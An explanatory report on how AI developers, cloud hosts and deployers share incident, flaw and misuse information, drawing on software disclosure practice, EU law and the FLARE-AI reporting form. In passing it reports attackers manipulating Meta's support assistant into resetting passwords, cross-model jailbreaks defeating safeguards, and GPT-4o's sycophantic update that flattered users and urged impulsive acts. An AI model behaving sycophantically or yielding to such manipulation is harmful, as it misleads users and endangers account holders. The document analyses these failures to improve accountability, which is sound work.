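# Incident disclosure between AI model developers and the companies that deploy their models

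## Developers, deployers and the incidents they each see

Many AI products are made by at least two companies. The developer trains a model (the program that produces the text, code or images) and makes it available to others. The deployer uses it in a product, a service or an internal process, such as a bank's chat window or a hospital's note-taking tool. Incident disclosure between the two is what they tell each other when the product harms someone, nearly does so, or turns out to have a weakness. Here, a notice is a message of this kind from one company to the other, and a report is one sent to a public authority.

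Often a cloud host sits between the developer and the deployer, running the developer's model on its own servers and selling access to it, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google all do. The full chain then runs from developer to cloud host to deployer to end user, who may not know whose model they are using. These roles can overlap. A deployer that fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on its own data, also acts as a developer. NTIA, a US government agency, made this point in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024). Under European Union law, a deployer that builds a product on someone else's model can count as a "provider".

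Sometimes the same company provides and deploys an AI system. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) describes a case from April 2026 in which attackers talked Meta's AI support assistant into resetting the passwords of Instagram accounts. Meta had both provided and deployed the assistant, so the staff who could fix it and the staff who heard the complaints worked for the same company. When two or three companies share these roles, they have to share information about incidents with each other, and how much they need to share depends a good deal on how the deployer accesses the model.

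### Three ways to reach a model

The simplest way for a deployer to use a model is through the developer's own interface. The deployer's software sends each prompt to the developer's servers and gets an output back, so the developer processes all of the text but may not keep it. Under *API and data retention*, which covers Anthropic's Claude models, Anthropic stores no prompts or outputs by default. The main exceptions are prompts and outputs from its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos from version 5 onwards, which it keeps for 30 days, and content flagged by its automated safety systems, which it may keep for up to two years. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the 30-day period exists because some misuse shows up only across many requests, so a filter that looks at one request at a time will miss it.

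Whoever holds those 30 days of traffic can look for that kind of misuse. When the deployer uses a model through a cloud host, that may not be the developer. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, customers must agree to possible review by Amazon before they can use Claude Fable. Anthropic sets this condition, but according to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon stores and reviews the traffic, and Anthropic receives none of the content. With older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, neither company keeps any traffic, so the deployer's own logs may be the only record of what the model wrote. With OpenAI's models, Amazon retains only the traffic flagged by its classifiers, or automated filters, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

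For models it classes as "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days, and both Google and the model's developer run detection tools on the logs. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* sets these terms and also requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to share the data with Anthropic. Anthropic tells customers that retained data on Google's platform stays inside the cloud provider's environment. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic's tools run on logs that never leave Google's systems, but a deployer that needs to know would be wise to ask whether they do.

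Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service, has opposite arrangements for OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft promises that prompts and outputs from OpenAI's models are not available to OpenAI, and Microsoft employees review suspected abuse. Microsoft also withholds prompts and outputs from the makers of the catalogue models that it hosts as a serverless service. For Claude, Microsoft describes Anthropic as the operator of the model and the processor of the data, although the computing happens in Microsoft's cloud. InfoQ (2026) adds that content flagged by the automatic safeguards can go to Anthropic's Trust and Safety staff. It also quotes a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, refuses to use Anthropic's models through Foundry because of how data is handled. That is one anecdote from Reddit, but it points to a real conflict, since some deployers will not grant the access that would help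 a developer notice trouble.

The third route is to download the model. Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the weights) are public, without involving the developer. The deployer then holds all the prompts and outputs and can retrain the model or remove its safeguards. The developer cannot withdraw or repair copies already downloaded, though it can publish a better version and hope that people switch. Cloud hosts also offer open-weight models, sometimes with lighter monitoring. Amazon, for example, exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from the retention it applies to OpenAI's other models.

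| Route | Who holds prompts and outputs | Who can change the model | Who is likely to hear of harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own interface | The deployer, if it keeps logs; the developer, for as long as its retention terms allow | The developer | The deployer |
| Cloud host | The deployer, if it keeps logs; often the host; the developer only on some hosts and for some models | The developer, through new versions; the deployer, where the host offers fine-tuning | The deployer |
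| Downloaded weights | The deployer alone | The deployer | The deployer |

The last column is the same in every row because people who come to harm complain to the company whose name is on the product, if they complain to anyone. On the first two routes, another company controls changes to the model, and Allmendinger and colleagues note that providers can change how a system behaves without notifying deployers. A deployer controls the instructions it gives the model and the data and tools it connects, but it may find out about a change to the underlying model only when its product starts behaving oddly.

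### Incidents, near misses, flaws and misuse signals

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or takes a significant action that nobody authorised. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. A flaw is a repeatable weakness in a model or product that could lead to an incident, whether or not it already has. A misuse signal is evidence that someone is using a model for a harmful or forbidden purpose.

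Incidents and near misses happen at a particular time, while a flaw lasts until someone fixes it and can produce thousands of incidents. Misuse depends on what a person does with the model, which may be working as its developers intended.

Usage elsewhere is less settled, mostly over whether harm must actually occur. The OECD's definition requires an event that leads to harm, while the public AI Incident Database also accepts a "near harm event" (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that could have caused harm. The law tends to be narrower. The EU's "serious incident" covers four listed kinds of harm, and the "critical safety incident" of California, New York and Illinois covers four kinds of event involving the most capable models.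 If a contract requires a deployer to tell the developer about incidents, but defines an incident as an event that causes harm, the deployer does not have to report near misses.

### One dangerous answer, seen from each company

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain has a customer-service assistant on its website to answer questions about deliveries and refunds. The assistant runs on a developer's model, which the chain accesses through a cloud host. A customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can also take ibuprofen for a sore back, and the assistant tells her it is safe. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and ten days later she is in hospital.

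The pharmacy knows what instructions it gave the assistant, perhaps including one to pass medical questions to a pharmacist. It has the conversation if it keeps logs, and it will hear that the customer went to the hospital if she or her family connects this to the assistant's answer. It does not know whether the developer changed the model last month, or whether assistants at forty other companies are giving the same answer.

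The cloud host may have a copy of the exchange, but its filters screen for abuse, and a polite question about painkillers does not look like abuse. If the pharmacy uses the model through Bedrock, the developer never receives the text. If it uses the developer's own interface, the text passes through the developer's systems, but nothing in the enormous volume of traffic marks the wrong sentence as the one that put somebody in hospital. Unlike the pharmacy, the developer has the history of changes to the model, its own test results, and any complaints from other deployers.

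If the family complains after six weeks, a host or developer that deletes its logs after 30 days has nothing left to check. Someone also has to work out whether the model calls this pair of drugs safe whenever anyone asks, or whether the pharmacy's instructions pushed it into being reassuring. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that an incident report should identify the exact model and system version, and that developers and deployers should both keep change logs, because investigators may need to re-run the event under the same conditions. The pharmacy can try the question with and without its own instructions if the old version of the model is still available, but only the developer can say what changed between versions.

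If a pharmacist at the counter catches the mistake in time, the event is a near miss. The flaw is the same, but no customer is injured, so the pharmacy has much less reason to tell anyone. If a person spends several evenings asking the assistant which medicines would go unnoticed in a drink, that is a misuse signal, though a weak one if the pharmacy sees only a few odd questions. The same person may be asking about the rest of the plan in a recipe assistant that another company has built on the same model. Connecting the two sets of questions requires seeing activity across deployers. The developer might be able to do that on its own interface, but on Bedrock only Amazon could.

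Real cases show similar gaps. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies a set of tests for when an event deserves international attention to ten incidents. It identifies a class of incident in which the developer can observe the trigger, such as a model helping with a chemical or biological weapon, but not the harm, which happens outside its systems. The researchers chose the ten cases themselves, so the exercise cannot show how common this is, but the mechanism is hard to dispute because it follows from who holds which data. A companion piece, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado), reports that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and that intelligence services and journalists found them.

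Monitoring software does not close the gap by itself. Sidhu and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues (2025), who studied production incidents in generative AI cloud services and found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of them. Sidhu and colleagues also reviewed eleven developers' published safety frameworks and found that nine did not mention "downstream attribution", roughly the ability to trace an output in the world back to the model that produced it. Companies may do more in private than they publish, but a developer without that ability would struggle to recognise its model in a news story about the pharmacy.

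A developer can also detect some harms that a deployer can barely see. Gomez and colleagues quote an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. At the same rate, a deployer with 10,000 weekly users would have seven such people, too few to distinguish a pattern from chance. OpenAI could estimate the total because ChatGPT is its own product. If the same people were spread over several hundred deployers and three cloud hosts, it is doubtful that anyone would arrive at that total.

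### Sharing, reporting and response

In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It depends on trust and happens whether or not anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is the formal notification of a government body about an event that meets set criteria. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, often in a hurry, and the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams lead it.

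The Forum gives the typical direction of reporting as "industry → authority". The pharmacy's message to the developer does not clearly fit this scheme. It differs from information sharing because a specific event prompts it, and it is not reporting because it goes to a company. Response is the closest fit, and the Forum does list "affected parties" among those involved. But the Forum describes outside help as coming from lawyers, forensic and technical consultants, security contractors and public agencies, and does not mention the company whose product contains the model. It also describes the developer as leading the response, but in the pharmacy case the developer does not yet know about the incident.

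The Forum was writing about large-scale dangers such as biological and cyber misuse, and its categories suit that purpose reasonably well, but they suit the pharmacy less well. The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, and its sharing agreement has so far connected only its member companies, a few of which are also cloud hosts. Incident reports don't have to go to a government. Wei and Heim treat who submits reports and who receives them as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system.

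The first question, therefore, is what developers and deployers should tell each other. In 2024, NTIA outlined an answer in which developers inform deployers about intended uses, and deployers inform developers about refinements and actual impacts. That outline leaves open how serious an event must be to warrant notice, how quickly the notice should go, and how much of a customer's conversation it should include. The second question is whether companies send each other such notices now.

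## Vulnerability disclosure in software and its use for AI models

Software makers have had to notify each other of security flaws for decades. Most programs contain components written by someone else, so a flaw in one component can expose thousands of products, including some that the component's author has never heard of. A custom called coordinated vulnerability disclosure developed in response. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and only then publishes it. Most proposals for reporting flaws in AI models start from this custom.

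### From a private report to an installed fix

A case that goes well has seven steps:

1. The finder, often an independent researcher or a security firm, sends a private report to the maintainer, meaning the company or volunteer group that looks after the software.
2. The maintainer acknowledges the report and tries to reproduce the flaw. In *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that funds work on the web programming language PHP, tells maintainers to reply quickly even if they have nothing to say yet, and to promise only dates they can keep.
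3. The two sides agree on an embargo, a period in which neither publishes anything. This usually rests on trust. The private reporting tool on the code-hosting site GitHub does not even have a field for the date.
4. The maintainer writes and tests a fix, and may give it early to companies that redistribute the software, so that everyone can release it together.
5. The maintainer, or another organisation with the authority to issue numbers, gives the flaw a CVE identifier (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The number lets a hospital, a software vendor and a government agency know that they are talking about the same flaw.
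6. The maintainer publishes the fix with an advisory, which lists the affected versions, a severity score out of ten, and any stopgap for people who cannot update yet.
7. Companies whose products contain the component build the fix into their own updates, and their customers install them.

One careless person can ruin an embargo by disclosing early, while the last step fails whenever a company in the chain does nothing.

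If a flaw affects many vendors, the finder may not know who they all are, let alone have a contact at each. A coordinator can handle the disclosure instead. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which works out which companies are affected, passes them the details privately, and negotiates a common publication date. It can also publish the details when a vendor ignores the finder. Coordinators have to decide how many companies to tell, because telling more of them protects more customers on publication day but also makes an early leak more likely.

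Even without a leak, a fix can take a long time to reach any users. Willis (2025), of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap", the period when a component's maker has a fix but the companies that use the component have not yet added it to their products. Project Zero noticed this gap in its work on chips and their drivers. A chip maker can finish its fix and close the case while phones that contain the chip are still vulnerable.

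Project Zero already gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they met that deadline, another 30 days for people to install the fix. In July 2025 it began a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, it also publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days run out, but no technical details. A phone maker that sees its chip supplier on the list can then ask the supplier about the flaw without waiting to be told.

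Attackers can read the list too, but Willis says the entries are an alert and contain nothing that would materially help someone find the flaw. That is plausible for entries as vague as those in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* tracker, which on 3 November 2026 listed flaws in Apple's "Image Frameworks" that had been reported four days earlier. It may become less convincing as AI makes code easier to search, because knowing that a flaw exists would then be more useful to attackers. Willis also hoped that the trial would lead vendors and the companies downstream of them to set up better channels of their own, but a public list doesn't show whether they have.

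### Log4Shell and the problem of knowing what you run

Early warning only helps a company that knows what its products contain, and in December 2021 many companies discovered that they did not know. Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to keep logs, had a flaw that let attackers take over servers that used it. A security team at Alibaba Cloud had privately reported the flaw, soon nicknamed Log4Shell, to the library's volunteer maintainers on 24 November. Details became public on 9 December, and attacks followed almost at once.

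The maintainers released a first fix within days, though they had to issue several more. Finding where the library was used took much longer. Google's open-source security team counted more than 35,000 packages in the main public repository of Java software that depended on the affected code, about 8% of the total. Most of them used Log4j only indirectly, through a chain of other packages that was often five levels deep. A bank that had bought its claims software from a vendor could search its own code, find nothing, and still be exposed. One federal department told the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the episode in 2022, that it had spent 33,000 hours on its response.

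After Log4Shell, most people concluded that the remedy was a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of everything inside a product. AI products need something similar. The pharmacy chain with the customer-service assistant might well have bought it from a chatbot company, which reached the model through a cloud host. The developer would notify its direct customers, and the pharmacy would hear only if each company in between knew what it was running and passed the notice on.

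### The PHP leak of October 2026

PHP runs on about 70% of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026). In October 2026, its maintainers had to fix two flaws that let outsiders run their own code on a server, and the embargo broke two days before they planned to publish.

A developer found the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024 while repairing something else. Nobody knew of a practical way to exploit it at the time, and every possible repair risked breaking other people's software. The security team worked by consensus and could not choose a repair. In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the PHP Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure". On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently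 reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on 24 August.

From then on, the process looks exemplary. The eventual fix changed 390 files (Daubois, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*). The PHP project publishes source code, but most people get PHP as a package from someone else, so the fix had to go through Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and the makers of ready-built server images. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, reports that OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts where the PHP team knew nobody, and that the PHP team helped firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepare rules for sites that would be slow to update. Everyone was to publish on Thursday 22 October.

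On the Tuesday, someone posted anonymously about the flaws on a technology forum, and Calif published a demonstration video by mistake. Copies of the video circulated after Calif deleted the original. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed the flaws and gave their CVE numbers. PHP announced that it would release the fix the next day, but reserved the right to release it sooner if details became public (Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*). It could not release the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

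For most of a day, website owners knew that something was badly wrong but had no fix and no official instructions. Plenty of unofficial advice circulated, and Daubois, who works on the PHP security team, found that the rumours were right about the danger but wrong about most of the details. The most repeated advice was a settings change that helped with only one of the two flaws. The official advisory's preferred stopgap for the other appeared in none of the write-ups that Daubois read. An embargo keeps information from attackers and also means that users get correct advice from people who have read the code, and the leak deprived PHP's users of both benefits.

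Early on Wednesday the security firm Chainguard, which had received the fix in advance like other distributors, released it to its customers more than six hours before everybody else. This allowed attackers to study the fix and work backwards to the flaw, a process that AI has made much faster. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, finds those reports unconvincing.

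Some evidence supports Lorenc's case. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the release, and Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) gives the date as 17 October, three days before the public leak. Attackers may therefore have already known about the flaws. But an attempt doesn't show that they had a working exploit, and the PHP Foundation found none that worked among the programs circulating on the Tuesday night. Even if attacks had begun, that would be a reason to bring forward the release for everyone, whereas Chainguard protected its own customers in a way that raised the risk to everyone else.

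Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the Wednesday. InfoQ reports that, nearly five years after Log4Shell, operators spent the day trying to work out whether they ran PHP, where to get the package and how to tell that it had arrived. Greig cites a Cisco Talos estimate that roughly half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. Whittaker judges that a wave of mass hacking was largely averted, while Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The lack of a catastrophe does not settle this, since either a good response or an exaggerated threat could explain it. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that the repair was incomplete and that PHP had to finish it in November.

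### The Cyber Resilience Act

Nearly everything in the PHP case was voluntary. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes parts of this practice mandatory for "products with digital elements", roughly software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, the company that sells the product under its own name.

Article 13(6) requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component, including an open-source component, to report it up the supply chain to whoever makes or maintains the component. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share that too. Article 14(8) requires notice down the chain when a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product or that a severe security incident has occurred. The manufacturer must inform the affected users and, where appropriate, all users, and tell them about anything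 they can do to protect themselves.

Under Article 71, Article 14 applies from 11 September 2026, while Article 13 and most of the rest of the Act apply from 11 December 2027. Ireland's NCSC, in *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, confirms that the reporting duties have begun. A manufacturer must now warn its users about an attack under way, but the Act does not yet oblige it to tell the volunteers who maintain the broken component.

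Article 14 also requires reports to the authorities about exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available; for a severe incident, it is due within a month. All reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

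A notice from another company can start this clock. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that a manufacturer "becomes aware" in the same way whether the news comes from a customer complaint, a distributor or the press. This gives manufacturers a good reason to have someone read customers' messages, but it may also make their lawyers nervous about inviting more of them.

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that is also a product with digital elements can satisfy the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act. But the Cyber Resilience Act defines a "vulnerability" as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and a vulnerability counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. No one attacked the pharmacy's assistant, so neither duty would apply.

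### What changes when the flaw is in a model

The pharmacy case is a good test of how much of the software disclosure process applies to AI models. The pharmacy's assistant told a customer taking warfarin that ibuprofen was safe, and the pharmacy now sends the developer a notice.

Confirming the flaw is already difficult, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If it gets this question wrong 2% of the time, an engineer who asks it 20 times has a two-in-three chance of seeing no wrong answers (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67) and might reasonably close the case. The chance of at least one failure in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate, so the engineer needs about 150 tries for a 95% chance of catching the flaw. Meanwhile, if all the deployers' customers together ask the question 10,000 times a month, they get about 200 dangerous answers.

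Showing that a repair has worked takes even more effort. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is now below one in a thousand, the engineer needs about 3,000 tries without a failure. This is practical when software can check the answers, as it probably can for a known pair of drugs, but much less so when a doctor has to read each one. Ordinary software has intermittent bugs too, so AI models differ from it in degree, but the difference changes what a useful notice contains. A report that the model "failed 3 times in 200" helps the developer far more than a single screenshot.

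The next problem is identifying the version. An advisory for PHP can list the affected version numbers, and an operator can look up its own. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers said they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the person reached it, and the location, because laws differ, in order to fix a flaw. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products, such as the coding tool Cursor. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. The pharmacy could probably give the name and the channel, and its report should also include the instructions it gave the model.

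It is also harder to tell when a model has been fixed. The PHP team changed the code that caused the flaw. A developer can retrain a model to get the warfarin question right, but cannot easily be sure that the same mistake will not return with other wording, another language or another pair of drugs. Often the developer adds a filter, or the deployer changes its instructions to the model, and the underlying tendency remains. Software companies also use stopgaps, but they generally expect a proper repair to follow. A model may never get one, so an embargo that lasts "until the fix" might never end. A fixed deadline like Project Zero's therefore seems more suitable.

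Models have one clear advantage when the developer serves them from its own computers, because it can change them for every deployer at once. This leaves hardly any patch gap unless deployers have chosen to stay on an older version. The gap is worse than PHP's for open-weight models, because a deployer that has retrained its copy cannot simply install the developer's correction the way a website installs a new version of PHP.

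### Flaws that several developers share

Some weaknesses are shared by models from different companies. In 2023 Zou and colleagues showed that the same inputs could defeat the safeguards of chatbots from OpenAI, Google and, much less often, Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues call such flaws universal and consider them an acute problem, because whoever finds one has to report it separately to every company it affects. Researchers had asked Longpre and colleagues several times where to report a flaw found in more than one developer's models. They often had to submit multiple forms, each with its own questions and rules.

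Software products usually share a flaw because they share a component. Log4Shell affected thousands of products because they all contained the same library, which one group of maintainers could repair. Two models trained separately by different developers may share a weakness but have no common component to repair. The weakness may come from similar training data or methods, and each company has to find and test its own fix. A bill of materials would not reveal the connection unless both models descend from the same open-weight model.

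The developer that first learns of a weakness also has little commercial reason to tell its competitors. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same weakness. However, members of the Frontier Model Forum now exchange some jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards).

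### A common flaw report

Longpre and a different group of co-authors had already proposed a solution in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would write flaw reports in a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would open disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and promise not to take legal action against people who test models in good faith. New shared infrastructure would pass each report to all the companies it concerns. Their argument relied heavily on flaws that carry over from one developer's models to another's, because reporting such a flaw to one company protects only that company's customers.

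FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an attempt to build the standard form and the shared infrastructure, but only developers can make the promise to researchers. To prepare for FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The forms had little in common. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. People who receive reports said it matters a great deal whether the finder has already disclosed the flaw publicly or is about to, yet only CERT/CC and Google ask about this.

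A person reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the ordinary process stops and the reporter sees guidance on which authorities to contact, because merely possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30, covering such things as the system, the type of flaw, the harm, who suffers it and which of the developer's policies the flaw might break.

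In the pharmacy's case, the answers would be yes, probably no, and no. The pharmacy would see questions about the injury and could skip those about attackers. It would then have to decide for itself how much of a customer's medical conversation to attach.

FLARE-AI produces a structured file that other organisations' software can read. By default, FLARE-AI stores nothing, so the reporter can download the file and send it privately. The reporter can also choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases, and FLARE-AI delivers the report by email or through a direct connection. If the reporter names a particular model, FLARE-AI adds the relevant recipients automatically. The project's collaborators include CERT/CC, MITRE, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several of the collaborators have committed to connecting to the system.

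There is little evidence yet on how well the reporting form works. In trial sessions, security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. Their complaints included ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options, and the designers made changes. Such sessions help improve a form, but they cannot show that people report more flaws, that recipients deal with them sooner, or that a second developer fixes something because of a report that began with the first. Longpre and colleagues list reporting rates, the efficiency of triage (sorting reports by urgency) and coordination for future study. They also acknowledge that a system holding reports of many unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason for not storing reports.

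### Whether existing security channels are enough

There is a reasonable argument that none of this needs a new system. CERT/CC, MITRE and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have begun to handle AI vulnerabilities alongside ordinary software vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already run security reporting programmes, and eight of the twelve systems in the FLARE-AI survey coordinate to some extent with other organisations. In the PHP case, a small team working through existing disclosure channels took a flaw from a working attack to a published fix in 71 days, with help from OpenAI, security companies, Linux distributors and cloud hosts, many of which compete with each other.

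Making reports easier to send also creates more work for the people who read them. Between 1 July and 21 October, the PHP team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, in part because AI lets many more people look for bugs. A form that can send one weak report to a dozen developers could waste the time of every team that receives it. For anyone who already has a contact at CERT/CC, another reporting system is not obviously an improvement.

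The main reply is that the existing channels accept only some kinds of report. Three of the four developer forms in the survey take only vulnerabilities, and the fourth is OpenAI's form for reporting content. Google's programme sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. None of the four takes reports about another company's model. A security team that received the warfarin case could fairly close it because nobody had attacked anything. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues spoke to also did not know that the developers' own channels existed, and even fewer knew about the coordinators.

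The reply is right about scope, but it does not show that AI needs separate institutions. If an attacker can use the flaw, for example to make an assistant leak customers' data, the security channels already have experienced staff and established confidentiality practices, and it would be foolish to build those again. If the model is simply wrong in a dangerous way, either those channels must accept more kinds of reports or someone must create another channel. FLARE-AI's designers want to connect the existing systems rather than replace them, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears.

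Neither side offers deployers much. The experts behind FLARE-AI came from developers, safety organisations, coordinators, databases, universities and bug-bounty platforms, with no category for companies that build products on someone else's model. Its list of recipient types also omits deployers. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning or through dependence on another company's interface. PHP's maintainers gave distributors the fix before publication because those companies had to deliver it to everyone else. A pharmacy using a model with a known problem with drug interactions depends on what the developer chooses, or has agreed, to tell its customers.

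## What developers tell deployers when a model fails

Most of what a developer has agreed to tell its customers concerns their data. In the standard terms they published in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services all promised to notify a customer without undue delay if a security breach exposed its personal data. In Europe, Article 33(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation already requires this of any company that processes personal data for another. So if someone stole the pharmacy's chat logs from the developer's servers, the developer should tell the pharmacy. A clause of this kind would not apply when the assistant told a customer on warfarin that ibuprofen was safe, because that mistake did not involve a data breach.

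Developers also give notice before they retire a model. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice, and Amazon's was to give at least six months for models on Bedrock. OpenAI gave users of GPT-4.5 Preview three months. Most models have a dated version name, and a deployer that requests that exact version should keep getting the same weights until the retirement date. A deployer that requests the general name gets whatever the developer currently treats as the latest version. In either case, the filters, servers and other software around the model can still change, which can also alter its answers.

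None of the four companies promised, in those standard terms, to tell customers that a model had started giving dangerous answers. The terms left customers to check whether the outputs were good enough for their purposes. Service guarantees generally count failed requests, so a wrong answer about painkillers doesn't count as a failure if the request went through. Large customers such as hospital groups or banks may have negotiated better terms, as they often do, but their contracts are rarely public. Whether other customers hear about a safety failure depends on the developer noticing it and deciding to tell them.

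### How a fault becomes a notice

Before a developer notifies customers of a problem, whoever sees the first sign of it must recognise it as a fault and not normal variation. Triage staff then work out how serious it is and which models, dates and customers it affects. Someone also has to decide whether to tell customers at once or wait for a fix, and which channel to use.

A developer can disclose and resolve a failure very quickly when the fault is easy to count. On 10 January 2026, errors rose on the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that accepts very long inputs. *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026), a log on Anthropic's public status page, shows the first notice at 14:33 UTC, the cause identified by 15:00 and the incident closed at 15:41. Servers can count failed requests automatically, but a decline in the quality of answers is harder to detect that way. People usually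 have to notice it, and the developer's notice comes much later.

The channel also affects who learns about a failure, and when. A status page mostly reaches engineers who subscribe to it. An email goes to the address the customer gave when it opened the account, which may belong to somebody in accounts payable. A post-mortem, a published account of what went wrong, tends to be the most informative but comes last, and release notes only help deployers that read them regularly. If the pharmacy bought its assistant from a chatbot company, the pharmacy probably isn't on any of the developer's lists.

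### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the sycophancy.

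Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had produced good results, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Managers gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the model, a decision OpenAI now calls wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI first explained itself publicly late on Tuesday 29 April, after widespread user complaints, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains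 what went wrong* (2025). It published a fuller account on 2 May.

OpenAI publicly explained the update five days after launching it, a faster response than any in the Claude case below. But it had not announced the update, because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes said too little about the changes. Users had to work out for themselves that the model was different before they could complain.

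OpenAI addressed all of this to ChatGPT users, who numbered about 500 million a week according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It published no figure for the share of conversations affected. In its 2 May account, OpenAI did not discuss companies that build on GPT-4o or explain whether any version they could buy had the same problem. A firm running a mental-health app on GPT-4o would have had good reason to ask. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to describe their known limitations, but that promise was about models in ChatGPT.

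### Three bugs in Claude

Anthropic's problems in late summer 2025 lasted longer and directly affected deployers. Three bugs in the systems that serve Claude to customers made some of its answers worse, though the models themselves had not changed. Anthropic published *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) on 17 September, about six weeks after the first bug appeared.

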